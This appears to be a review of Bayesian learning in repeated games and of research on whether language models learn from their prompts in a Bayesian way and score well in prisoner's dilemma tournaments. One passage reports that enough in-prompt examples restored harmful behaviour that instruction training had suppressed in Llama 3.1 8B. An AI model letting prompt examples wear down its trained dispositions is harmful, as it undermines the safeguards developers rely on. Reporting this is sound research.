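Even when two players converge, they may converge to either cooperation or defection. Suppose each player believes the other plays grim trigger with probability $p$ and otherwise always defects, and the game continues after each round with probability 0.9. By the earlier calculation, each should open with cooperation if its $p$ is above 1/17, or about 5.9%.

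| Prior on grim trigger | Round one | Later rounds | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6% and 6%** | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | 30 and 30 |
| **5% and 5%** | Both defect | Both defect | 10 and 10 |
| **6% and 5%** | The 6% player cooperates, the 5% player defects | Both defect | 9 and 14 |

Every pair in the table has a grain of truth, meaning that each player thought the other's actual play was possible. This holds because a player who opens with cooperation and then adapts makes the same moves as grim trigger, and a player who opens with defection keeps defecting. From round two on, both players predict each other perfectly and their play is an equilibrium.

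The players in the 5% pair see each other defect and become certain that they have met a player who always defects. Their forecasts are right. But with a prior one percentage point higher, each would have cooperated, and if both had, each could have expected 20 more points. The players in the 6% pair see only cooperation and become just as certain that they have met grim trigger. More rounds don't help the 5% pair, because neither player has any reason to try cooperating. One accidental cooperation in round one wouldn't help either, because the other player would conclude that it had met grim trigger and had already set off the punishment with its own first defection.

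The equilibrium that Bayesian players reach therefore depends on their priors, so Bayesian learning doesn't remove the problem posed by the folk theorem, that a repeated game has too many equilibria.

The example's list has only two strategies, and it includes the players' best responses. Wyeth and colleagues describe a larger list from Kalai and Lehrer with the same property. It contains grim trigger and every variant that cooperates until some fixed round and then defects for good. A player who expects an opponent to start defecting in round 20 does best to start in round 19, and that plan is also on the list. It is much harder to construct a richer list with this property.

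### Nachbar's objection

Nachbar argued in 1997, and more generally in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, that a prior broad enough for a player to learn from will often leave out what a rational opponent would do. He considers the set of strategies that each player thinks the other might use, and asks that these sets meet three conditions. A set is *learnable* if the player's forecasts become accurate whenever the opponent plays a strategy in it. The sets are *consistent* if each player has a best or nearly best response within the set that the other player is learning about. A set is *diverse* if, for each strategy it contains, it also contains trivial variations, such as the same calculation with heads and tails swapped. The set of all strategies with a three-round memory is diverse, and so is the set of all strategies that a computer program could carry out.

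For a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy all three. The clearest case is matching pennies. Two players each show a coin, and one wins a point if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Diversity implies that for any non-random strategy the matching player uses, her opponent's set includes a strategy that does the same calculation and shows the opposite side every time. Nachbar calls this an "evil twin". The matching player loses every round against it, and if she learns to predict it, she will realize this and want to change. Her original strategy therefore cannot have been optimal. The same argument applies to every other non-random strategy in her set, and Nachbar extends it to strategies that randomize. So her best response must lie outside the set that her opponent is learning about.

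Players can avoid this problem if they rule out the right strategies in advance. But that requires them to have coordinated their beliefs before the game, and the learning theory was meant to explain how players come to have coordinated beliefs.

### Norman's reply

Norman argues that Nachbar requires players to be able to learn too much. For example, the couple choosing between the football and the ballet get nothing if they go separately. The evil twin of a partner who always goes to the football is one who always goes to the ballet. If she goes to the football expecting to meet him, they both get nothing. Two players who both optimize and both predict correctly would not keep doing this, so it doesn't matter whether either could learn such a path.

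Norman therefore requires only that players be able to learn the path that their own optimal play produces. He proves that this, together with consistency, is enough for convergence to an approximate equilibrium. In one of his examples, two players in a coordination game each know that the other's strategy depends on at most some fixed number of recent rounds, and they start with a uniform prior over all such strategies. Some nearly optimal strategies then end up coordinating, and the players learn to predict them. The players have to know the limit on memory because, without it, an opponent could always do something new that a uniform prior would not prepare them for.

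The reply does not work for every game. Whether it does depends on three numbers for each player: the most she can get from a fixed action if the opponent picks the reply that is worst for her, the most she can get from a fixed action if he picks the reply that is best for him, and her *minmax* payoff. The minmax is the lowest average payoff to which an opponent can hold her when she knows the odds of each of his actions.

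| Game | Worst reply for her | Best reply for him | Minmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** (5, 3, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Football or ballet** (3, 2, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| **Matching pennies** (win 1, lose 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Nachbar's impossibility result holds for players of any patience when the "worst reply" number is below the minmax for both players, as it is for football or ballet and for matching pennies. Norman's requirement runs into trouble only when the "best reply" number is below the minmax, as in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and similar games. Norman calls these games MM\*, and his impossibility result for them also requires the players to be fairly impatient. The problem is a realistic one in these games because an opponent who beats a player every round, whom Norman calls an "evil genius", is acting in his own interest.

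Neither impossibility result applies to the prisoner's dilemma, because neither its "worst reply" number nor its "best reply" number is below the minmax. For impatient players, Nachbar's reason is that defecting is always the better move within a round, so defecting forever is a best response whatever the player believes. This doesn't hold for a patient player, who does better to cooperate under some beliefs, as the 6% pair does. Not every prior will work for her, but neither result rules out learning. The choice of equilibrium remains a problem even when learning succeeds.

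Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, reached a similar conclusion about matching pennies with a different argument. A rational player randomizes only when heads and tails have exactly equal expected payoffs, which almost never happens if the payoffs are changed by small random amounts. But if the players don't randomize, then either they fail to predict each other, or one of them can predict the other's move and irrationally fails to exploit it. Foster and Young conclude that in very simple games of this kind, players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately.

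### Strategies that include their own Bayesian players

The class of ordinary computer programs does not contain the best responses to beliefs about the class itself, because a player who could predict every program would have to be more powerful than a program. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a rich class of strategies that does contain them, using a *reflective oracle*. This is an imaginary device that any program can consult about the behaviour of any program, including programs that consult the device.

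A program can query the oracle about whether some program will produce a given output with a probability above, say, 50%. If the probability is higher or lower, the oracle answers correctly. If it is exactly 50%, the oracle may answer at random. This exception prevents a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to give, and then give the other one. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers at random with even odds, the program gives each output half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

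The oracle lets a Bayesian-optimal player work out its best move without getting stuck in an endless simulation, so the player's own strategy belongs to the class of strategies it is learning about. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes from this that each such player has a grain of truth, even when the others are equally powerful Bayesian players.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It focused on players who don't know the game and who act on hypotheses drawn at random from their posterior, because purely Bayesian players may never explore enough. The 2025 paper proves that Bayesian players in a known repeated game come to play an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the present round end up randomizing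 about evenly. These results don't contradict Nachbar, because his diversity condition requires every random strategy in the set to have a non-random counterpart, but the oracle allows some random strategies that have none.

These results show that mutual Bayesian learning is coherent, but hardly show that real players do it. No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can produce better and better approximations to one, but it cannot compute how close they are. All the players must also use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify, though they speculate that something similar might hold among members of a common culture. For language models, Kang assumes a grain of truth and excludes the MM\* games, then proves convergence for models that act on sampled hypotheses.

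### Players who also predict themselves

The players so far have treated their own choices as separate from the world they are trying to predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead studies *embedded* agents, which hold beliefs about the whole world, including themselves, and predict their own actions too. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, see this as a natural model of AI agents built on language models, which predict actions and observations with the same network.

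In the equation for Bayesian-optimal play, the probability of the opponent's next move, $P(b\mid h)$, depends on the history $h$ but not on the player's own move in the same round. An embedded agent instead uses $P(b\mid h,a)$, which also depends on its own move $a$. If it thinks the opponent reasons much as it does, its own choice to cooperate is evidence that the opponent is choosing to cooperate too.

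Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and suppose the agent believes that the other player will make the same choice as itself with probability $r$, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is worth $3r$ and defecting is worth $r+5(1-r)$, so cooperation is at least as good when

$$3r\ge 5-4r,\qquad\text{that is, when } r\ge\tfrac57.$$

An exact copy has $r=1$, and the agent cooperates. Someone who merely tends to think alike, with $r$ at 60%, is not similar enough.

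In a repeated game, a much weaker link can be enough. The two players in the earlier example each put 5% on grim trigger and so defected forever. Let $a$ be the probability a player gives to the other playing grim trigger, given that the player itself opens with cooperation, and $b$ the same probability given that it opens with defection. Cooperating is worth $9+21a$ and defecting $10+4b$. With $b$ at 5%, the player should cooperate once $a$ reaches about 5.7%. It should therefore cooperate if its own decision to do so raises its estimate from 5% to just 6%.

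This leads to a different notion of equilibrium, which Meulemans and colleagues call an *embedded equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same. In an embedded equilibrium, no player expects to gain from a change after taking into account what that change would indicate about the other player. Two copies cooperating in a single-round prisoner's dilemma are therefore in an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. When the players' choices are independent, $P(b\mid h,a)$ equals $P(b\mid h)$, and an embedded agent has no extra reason to cooperate.

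Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to give their agents a grain of truth, and they start them with a prior that favours simple worlds. A world containing two similar agents takes less information to describe than one containing two unrelated agents, so the agents expect some similarity. This does not establish that they expect enough to cooperate in a single-round dilemma, which requires a lot. The convergence theorem also covers only a *subjective* version of the equilibrium, in which each agent responds well to what it believes about the similarity. An agent that always cooperates never finds out what its partner would have done had it defected, so it could overestimate the similarity indefinitely. Experiments are needed to determine whether the choices of real language models are correlated in this way.

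The main philosophical objection comes from *causal decision theory*, which judges an action only by what it causes. A player's choice has no effect on whether its twin cooperates, and defecting earns more points either way. On this view, an embedded agent that cooperates gives up points and gains only evidence that its twin is cooperating too. Embedded agents instead follow *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it.

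Evidential reasoners can point out that two copies who think their way get 3 points each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. Causal reasoners reply that each cooperating copy does well because its partner cooperates, and that either could still have had 5 by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view. They argue that similarities between agents are real information, which an agent throws away if it treats its choice as independent of the rest of the world. They also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who constructed cases in which causal reasoners make plans that they later want to abandon. None of these arguments refutes the causal theorist, who can accept that the similarity is real and still deny that it is a reason to cooperate.

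The two theories agree about scripted opponents, whose moves depend only on the history, so the payoff gap against them doesn't depend on which theory is right. The theories can also agree for much of a repeated game between copies, because cooperating early can cause cooperation later. They disagree about the last round of a game of known length, where a causal reasoner defects even against an exact copy. That defection is the first step of the backward-induction argument, so the argument fails for an evidential reasoner who knows it is playing an exact copy and therefore cooperates.

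## Is a language model's learning from its prompt Bayesian, and does scale bring it closer?

The convergence theorems describe players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but language models aren't programmed to do this. Their ability to learn from a record of play is a by-product of training to predict the next token. Researchers have mostly studied this ability outside games, with coin flips, flight bookings and medical cases. Models' learning from their prompts resembles Bayesian updating but fails exact tests of it. In the cleanest comparison of model sizes, larger models came closer to the optimum but still fell well short. Training on a Bayesian player's choices helped much more than increasing model size, and so did letting recent models reason before they answer.

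### Inferring the kind of document

A biography usually stays a biography from beginning to end, and a recipe stays a recipe. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out from the words so far which kind of document it is reading. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that in-context learning comes from this. They call the hidden kind a *concept*, $c$. A model that fitted its training text perfectly would predict

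$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_c p(\text{next}\mid c,\text{prompt})\,p(c\mid\text{prompt}).$$

A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions under each concept, weighted by the concept's posterior probability. A Bayesian player forecasts an opponent's next move in the same way, with strategies in place of concepts.

In their example, the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3's most likely continuation is "Polish". To see how the formula produces this, suppose a prompt can follow only two patterns, names with nationalities (prior 20%) or names with occupations (prior 80%). The right nationality comes next with probability 0.6 under the first pattern and 0.06 under the second. With no examples, the probability of "Polish" is $0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.06$, or about 17%. Each example is ten times as likely under the nationality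 pattern, so the posterior on that pattern rises to 71% after one example and 96% after two. The probability of "Polish" rises to 45% and then 58%.

One difficulty is that a list of unrelated examples is unlike ordinary text. Real biographies don't end one sentence with "German" and start the next with "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie, Liang and colleagues proved that predictions still approach the best possible as examples accumulate, provided that each example supplies more evidence about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure.

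They also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. These networks learned from examples in their prompts, while networks trained on text from a single concept did not. The five-concept networks could not learn a new concept from examples, which resembles the failure of a player whose prior lacks a grain of truth.

Accuracy improved with size, but the evidence is weaker beyond 12 layers. In one setting, accuracy rose from 60% with 4 layers to 81% with 12 and 85% with 16. The margins of error for the two larger networks overlap, and in another setting both scored 98%. They also predicted the training text equally well, so if the gain from 12 to 16 layers is real, it came from something other than a better fit to that text. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 96% in the first setting with about as many parameters as the 4-layer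 network.

### The martingale test

All this shows that Bayesian updating could emerge from next-word prediction, but it doesn't show that it does in commercial models. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by checking for a property that every Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data doesn't matter.

Take a coin of unknown bias that has come up heads in two of three flips. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 3/5 on the next flip. Now let this Bayesian make up the next flip, drawing it from those same odds, and then predict the one after. If the made-up flip is heads, the probability of heads becomes 4/6, and if it is tails, 3/6. On average that is

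$$\tfrac35\cdot\tfrac46+\tfrac25\cdot\tfrac36=\tfrac35,$$

exactly where it started. This has to be so, because a flip that the predictor made up contains no information about the coin. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. A cruder predictor might give 80% to whichever side is ahead and 50% to each side in a tie. It starts at 80% heads but averages 74% after one made-up flip, so it has changed its mind without learning anything.

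Falck and colleagues gave models a list of observations, had them generate many continuations, and checked whether the predictions drifted more than a Bayesian's would by chance. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

- With 50 coin flips in the prompt and 25 generated, most models passed, but GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. With 100 generated flips, failures were more common.
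- With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.
- With short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed.

They also measured how quickly the models became more certain as the number of coin flips grew. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were slower than a Bayesian, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when there were only a few flips.

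Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are weak evidence for this, because a model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in a hundred steps. For this reason, they relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers. The failures on 50 generated numbers and 40 generated patient records are harder to explain by accumulated errors.

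The results show no steady improvement with scale. On coin flips, the largest GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that the training that makes models follow instructions may explain this. Mistral 7B was among the most Bayesian models in the coin experiments, along with a GPT-3 more than twenty times its size. All of these models are several generations old, and they continued the data without reasoning first.

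### Bayesian learning curves

A model can fail an exact test and still be roughly Bayesian. If it is, its accuracy should rise with the number of examples along a particular curve, which Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. In its simplest form, the right task has prior $\rho_+$ and gives each correct answer probability $P_+$, while the alternatives together have prior $\rho_-$ and give it $P_-$. After $n$ examples, the expected probability of the correct answer is

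$$\frac{\rho_+P_+^{Kn+1}+\rho_-P_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{Kn}+\rho_-P_-^{Kn}}.$$

$K$ sets how much each example counts. With $K=1$ and the numbers from the Marie Curie example, the formula gives the same 17%, 45% and 58%. A learner with $K=0.5$ would need two examples to update as far as an ideal learner does after one.

Arora and colleagues fitted this curve to small networks trained on the kind of artificial text that Xie, Liang and colleagues used. When they fitted it to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest, it had a lower average error than three non-Bayesian formulas. On seven Gemma and Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the four formulas fitted about equally well, with average errors of between 16% and 17%. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proven that language models are Bayesian.

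The Bayesian curve fit the larger models better on the whole. Its error was 14% for Llama 3.2 1B, 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 9% for Llama 3.1 405B. But the non-Bayesian formulas improved by just as much, so the larger models' learning curves were easier to describe in general rather than more Bayesian.

In the artificial-text experiments, networks with only one or two layers didn't learn from examples. Among those that did, longer examples raised $K$, especially in the larger networks. Larger networks also needed more fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) to shift their prior toward the favoured concept. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reviews a related result, in which networks' in-context learning methods approach Bayesian ones as the networks get larger. That is evidence that capacity helps when the training tasks are simple and known, but it's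 weaker evidence about models trained on the web.

Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The training lowered the model's prior on harmful behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt brought the behaviour back. The record of a repeated game is also a long list of examples, so a disposition that developers train into a model might weaken as the record grows, though these experiments didn't involve games.

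### Learning a traveller's preferences

A flight-booking task provides the clearest measurement of how far language models are from a Bayesian optimum. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) simulated 624 travellers, each with fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which the traveller wanted. After every round, the researchers test it on 100 new sets of flights without giving feedback.

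The benchmark is a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by assigning equal probability to all 624 travellers, updates those probabilities after each choice, and reaches 81% accuracy after five rounds. Guessing would give 33%, and human participants reached 47%.

| Accuracy after five rounds | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller model after Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2** (9B and 27B) | 37% | 40% | 76% |
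| **Llama 3** (8B and 70B) | 38% | 58% | 75% |
| **Qwen 2.5** (7B and 32B) | 37% | 49% | 68% |

The first two columns are a fairly clean test of model size, because the models in each pair come from the same family. The larger model did better in every pair. Its gap to the Bayesian Assistant was 23 points for Llama, compared with 43 for the smaller model, but the gap hardly changed for Gemma. The smaller models learned almost nothing between the first round and the fifth. Two commercial models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 42% and 51%.

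Asking the models to reason step by step, presenting the flights as plain numbers, or extending the task to 30 rounds did not meaningfully improve the results. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option.

*Bayesian teaching* means fine-tuning a model on transcripts of the Bayesian Assistant's interactions, including its mistakes. Qiu and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on transcripts of an oracle that always recommends the right flight. Llama 3 8B reached 75% with the Bayesian Assistant and 62% with the oracle. Qiu and colleagues had expected Bayesian teaching to work better, because a model copying the Bayesian Assistant's best guesses would learn to stay uncertain and to revise. An oracle's correct choice in round one can't teach a model how to use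 evidence, because there is no evidence yet.

After Bayesian teaching, the models agreed with the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time, and an 8-billion-parameter model outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model that had not been taught this way. The skill also carried over to choosing hotels and shopping for real products on the web, but in all these tasks the model infers one customer's fixed tastes.

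### Newer models that reason first

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, varied the model's release year, whether it reasoned before answering, and whether it could run code. In one of their two tasks, an artificial science problem called ProteinWorld, the model has to identify a protein's class from a series of measurements. For each problem, a language model invents new names for the classes and experiments, and the probabilities that connect them are random, so the tested model can't rely on memory. After each measurement, the researchers compare the tested model's stated probabilities with those of a Bayesian who has seen the same evidence.

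Modern models with reasoning computed the correct posterior exactly and stayed consistent over ten or more observations, while models without reasoning violated Bayes' rule. When the reasoning models could also run code, they came close to the right answer even on problems with no exact formula.

This is the strongest evidence so far that scaling helps, but the result changed because of reasoning effort and access to tools. It doesn't necessarily contradict Qiu and colleagues' finding that step-by-step prompting didn't help, because they tested models from before most developers trained models specifically to reason. ProteinWorld also provides a short list of hypotheses and a fixed prior, whereas a model that meets an unfamiliar opponent has to come up with both.

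### Do stated probabilities match decisions?

A model that can state the right probabilities may not act on them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with four medical tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked whether it would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

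If the stated probability includes all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, its decision should add none. But if, among patients given a 30% chance of heart disease, those the model then diagnosed turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the decision drew on information that the 30% left out. The test requires no assumption about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, and it allows for some randomness in the decision.

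All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, some by much more than others. Knowing Llama 4 Scout's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15%. The reduction was about 5 or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5's reduction averaged 6.2% with minimal reasoning and 4.9% with high reasoning, a difference well within the margin of error. In all but one combination, though, the decisions were consistent with the model becoming more likely to give a diagnosis as its stated probability rose.

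Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, the probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities given each possible value of another detail, weighted by how likely each value is. The models usually did considerably worse on this than a simple statistical baseline, and the models whose decisions best matched their probabilities weren't reliably the most consistent.

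Other experiments are somewhat more favourable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models decide which contracts to accept, and found their decisions approximately rational given their own stated chances of success. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that capable models' stated probabilities are informative, but that models don't always follow an instruction to act above a certain probability. Overall, a strong model's stated probability is a useful but incomplete guide to what it will do.

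### Exploration and regret

In the flight task, the traveller reveals the right answer whatever the model recommends, so the model can learn without giving anything up. Researchers study the harder case with *bandit problems*, in which a player learns about an option only by choosing it.

Suppose a player has 20 pulls. Machine A pays half a point every time. Machine B pays either 1 point every time, with probability 20%, or nothing at all. A myopic player never touches B, because its expected payoff is only 0.2, and finishes with 10 points. A player who tries B once and then keeps to the better machine expects

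$$0.2\times20+0.8\times(0+19\times0.5)=11.6.$$

*Regret* is the total that the best machine would have given, minus what the player earned. The myopic player's expected regret grows by 0.1 points a pull, reaching 2 points after 20 pulls and 10 after 100. The player who tests B has an expected regret of 0.4 points however long the game lasts. Researchers therefore look at how regret grows as well as at its size. A player whose regret per round falls toward zero eventually does about as well as if it had known the best option from the start.

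Bayesian-optimal play gives the lowest possible regret on average over the prior, since the best machine's total doesn't depend on what the player does. Good forecasts don't guarantee optimal play, because the myopic player in this example has exactly the right beliefs about B but loses points by never acting to improve those beliefs. A model could therefore pass the martingale test, or match the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, and still explore badly.

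Filbry and colleagues examined one part of this skill, choosing what to find out. In ProteinWorld and a version of Twenty Questions, the model selects its own experiments, and they compare the probability it finally assigns to the truth with that of a Bayesian who also selects its own. The standard measure of an experiment is how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty. With four equally likely animals, a question that splits them two and two yields one bit of information, while asking about a single animal yields about 0.8. A model that updates poorly can end up with wrong beliefs, which then lead it to ask uninformative questions. But the model's only aim in these tasks is to learn, so it never has to weigh information against payoff, as a player must when deciding whether to defect to test a cooperative partner.

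### What carries over to repeated games

The coin, the traveller and the protein don't respond to the model, so these results apply most directly to opponents that choose each move with fixed odds. The order of such an opponent's past moves doesn't help predict its next one.

The simple martingale test doesn't apply against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because the order of moves matters. Even an ideal player expects grim trigger's next move to differ from its move ten rounds later if someone is likely to defect in between. The model also can't treat the record as a sample someone else collected, since its own moves make up half of it and influenced the rest.

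An opponent that is itself learning is even less like anything these experiments tested. Kang's convergence proof assumes that Bayesian learning from the prompt extends to opponents' strategies. Kang cites several papers as showing that language models are Bayesian in-context learners in stationary, repeated settings, but one of them, by Falck and colleagues, rejects that hypothesis. Filbry and colleagues' results make Kang's assumption more plausible for models that reason, at least when there are few possible strategies and the prompt lists them.

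## Do larger and newer models score better in repeated games?

Newer language models usually earn more points in repeated games than the models they replaced. There is much less evidence that larger models outscore smaller ones, because most published comparisons change size and generation together. A higher score can also come from a tendency that happens to work well against the particular opponents, or from material about the game in the training data, rather than from better inference about the opponent.

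### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Akata and colleagues released their comparison as a preprint in 2023 and published an extended version in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They had models play each other in 144 two-player games, each with two options per player and repeated for ten rounds. The preprint covers three OpenAI models. The published version adds Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The newest of the five models dates from 2023.

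The games in the catalogue fall into six families. In win–win games, the same outcome is best for both players, and in second-best games, both do better by settling for their second choice. The football-or-ballet game belongs to the biased family. A model's score is the points it earned as a share of the most it could have earned if both players had played to maximise that model's points.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 70B |
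|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Win–win** | 99% | 97% | 99% | 88% | 92% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma family** | 81% | 84% | 87% | 84% | 73% |
| **Biased** | 63% | 76% | 80% | 79% | 63% |
| **Second-best** | 47% | 69% | 76% | 74% | 49% |
| **All six families** | 73% | 84% | 85% | 81% | 70% |

Each OpenAI release scored higher overall than the one before, but nearly all of the gain came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3 already scored 99% in win–win games, which left almost no room for improvement. Newer models didn't always score higher across companies, since Claude 2 and Llama 2 both came out after GPT-4 but scored lower.

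The percentages are hard to interpret because the maximum is often impossible to reach. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player earns the maximum only by defecting in every round against someone who always cooperates, so even the best player can't earn it against an opponent who retaliates.

### A payoff gap for GPT-4

The models' play in a second experiment can be compared with the Bayesian optimum. Akata and colleagues had each model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against each of three scripted opponents. Both players got 8 points if they cooperated and 5 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other player got 0. One opponent always defected, one always cooperated, and one defected in the first round and cooperated from then on.

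None of these three opponents reacts to the other player's moves, so the best response to each is to defect in every round. A Bayesian-optimal player who knew it faced one of the three would do so without needing to learn which. The table compares the models' published scores with the score from always defecting, weighting the opponents equally.

| | Always defects | Always cooperates | Defects once | Average | Payoff gap |
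|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian-optimal** | 50 | 100 | 95 | 81.7 | 0 |
| **Claude 2** | 40 | 98 | 88 | 75.3 | 6.3 |
| **GPT-4** | 45 | 80 | 90 | 71.7 | 10.0 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 20 | 98 | 74 | 64.0 | 17.7 |
| **GPT-3 and Llama 2 70B** | 0 | 80 | 72 | 50.7 | 31.0 |

The gap shrinks from 31 points to 18 to 10 over three OpenAI releases, an apparent progression toward Bayesian-optimal play. However, GPT-3 and Llama 2 cooperated in every round against every opponent, including the one that always defected. A preference for one of the two letters would have produced the same record, so their scores aren't evidence that they were playing the game.

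Most of the points GPT-4 lost came from cooperating for all ten rounds with the partner who always cooperated. This is partly excusable, since a selfish player with a cautious prior would also cooperate, but that player would defect in the last round. In further tests, GPT-4 didn't adjust to the last round or to changes in the chance of the game continuing. This suggests that it planned poorly or was pursuing something other than its own points. The second is possible because the basic prompt gave the payoffs but didn't say what to aim for.

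Scores also depend heavily on the opponents. Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 generally played better than the other models, and it did beat their average. Yet over all eight opponents (three scripts and five models), GPT-4 averaged 73 points a game, Claude 2 averaged 79, and the script that always defected averaged 80. Two of the five models never defected and the scripts never retaliated, so a model could have earned the top score by always defecting, without learning anything about its opponents.

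### Turn-taking, and predicting before acting

GPT-4 did worse at taking turns. In Akata and colleagues' version of football or ballet, when both players choose the same outing, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. A scripted partner alternated between the two outings, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite, so it matched its partner only half the time, which gives 50 points over ten rounds. Following the pattern from the start would have given it 85. The result persisted when the researchers changed the option names, the payoffs and the cover story.

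When asked to predict its partner's next move, GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from round five when playing and from round three when observing the same game. It could therefore recognise the pattern even though it didn't follow the pattern in its own moves.

This suggested a remedy called *social chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model predicts the other player's move before choosing its own. With this prompting, GPT-4 began to alternate from round five in the published version and from round six in the 2023 preprint. Only the prompting changed, not the weights, so the gain came from a small increase in reasoning effort.

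The improvement carried over to human partners. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people and told them they might play a person or a machine, but had all of them play GPT-4. Against the version that predicted first, people earned about 0.7 points more per round in the football-or-ballet game because the players matched more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly but people's scores hardly changed. People were also more likely to think the predicting version was human.

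### Seven evolutionary tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros tested later models against tougher opponents. Their basic tier (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and advanced tier (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each played two tournaments, one with a 10% chance of each match ending after every round and one with a 25% chance. The advanced tier also played one with a 75% chance, and another with a 10% chance in which the researchers kept adding a random player. A seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. In all, the models made 31,949 decisions.

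The first six tournaments began with two copies each of twelve players, ten of them programmed and two of them language models. Every copy played every other, which makes 276 matches. Successful players then multiplied. If a player has $N$ copies and averages $F$ points per move, and the average across players is $\bar F$, it gets

$$N\left(\frac{F}{\bar F}\right)^2$$

copies in the next phase, rounded to a whole number and adjusted to keep the total at 24. Each tournament lasted five phases.

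| Tournament | Gemini, points per move | OpenAI, points per move | Final copies: Gemini, OpenAI, Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic, 10%** | 2.54 (8th) | 2.67 (7th) | 2, 2, 3 |
| **Advanced, 10%** | 2.79 (7th) | 2.80 (6th) | 2, 3, 7 |
| **Basic, 25%** | 2.56 (9th) | 2.57 (7th) | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Advanced, 25%** | 2.72 (4th) | 2.66 (8th) | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Advanced, 75%** | 2.21 (4th) | 2.17 (7th) | 16, 0, 0 |
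| **Advanced, 10%, random player re-added** | 2.83 (7th) | 2.75 (8th) | 3, 2, 4 |

At both 10% and 25%, the advanced models from both companies earned 0.09 to 0.25 points more per move than the basic ones. Their rankings improved less reliably. At 25%, OpenAI's model fell from seventh to eighth even though its score rose. This can happen when the whole field earns more, as it does when two of its members become more cooperative. Gemini's cooperation rate rose from the basic to the advanced tier, from 63% to 85% at 10% and from 47% to 77% at 25%.

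The advanced models also had little room to score higher. Cooperating is the best play against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and it earns 3 points a move. Defecting is the best play against a random player and also averages 3 points, and roughly the same is true against a player who alternates between cooperation and defection. A model averaging 2.80 against these opponents is already close to the maximum, so a much better reasoner could not have scored much higher.

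Population counts also miss small differences in score. A player with two copies has to score about 12% above average to gain a third, and more than 13% below average to lose one. In the advanced 25% tournament, no population changed in five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a sweet spot where many strategies can coexist, but it may only mean that no player's score was far enough from the average to change its count after rounding.

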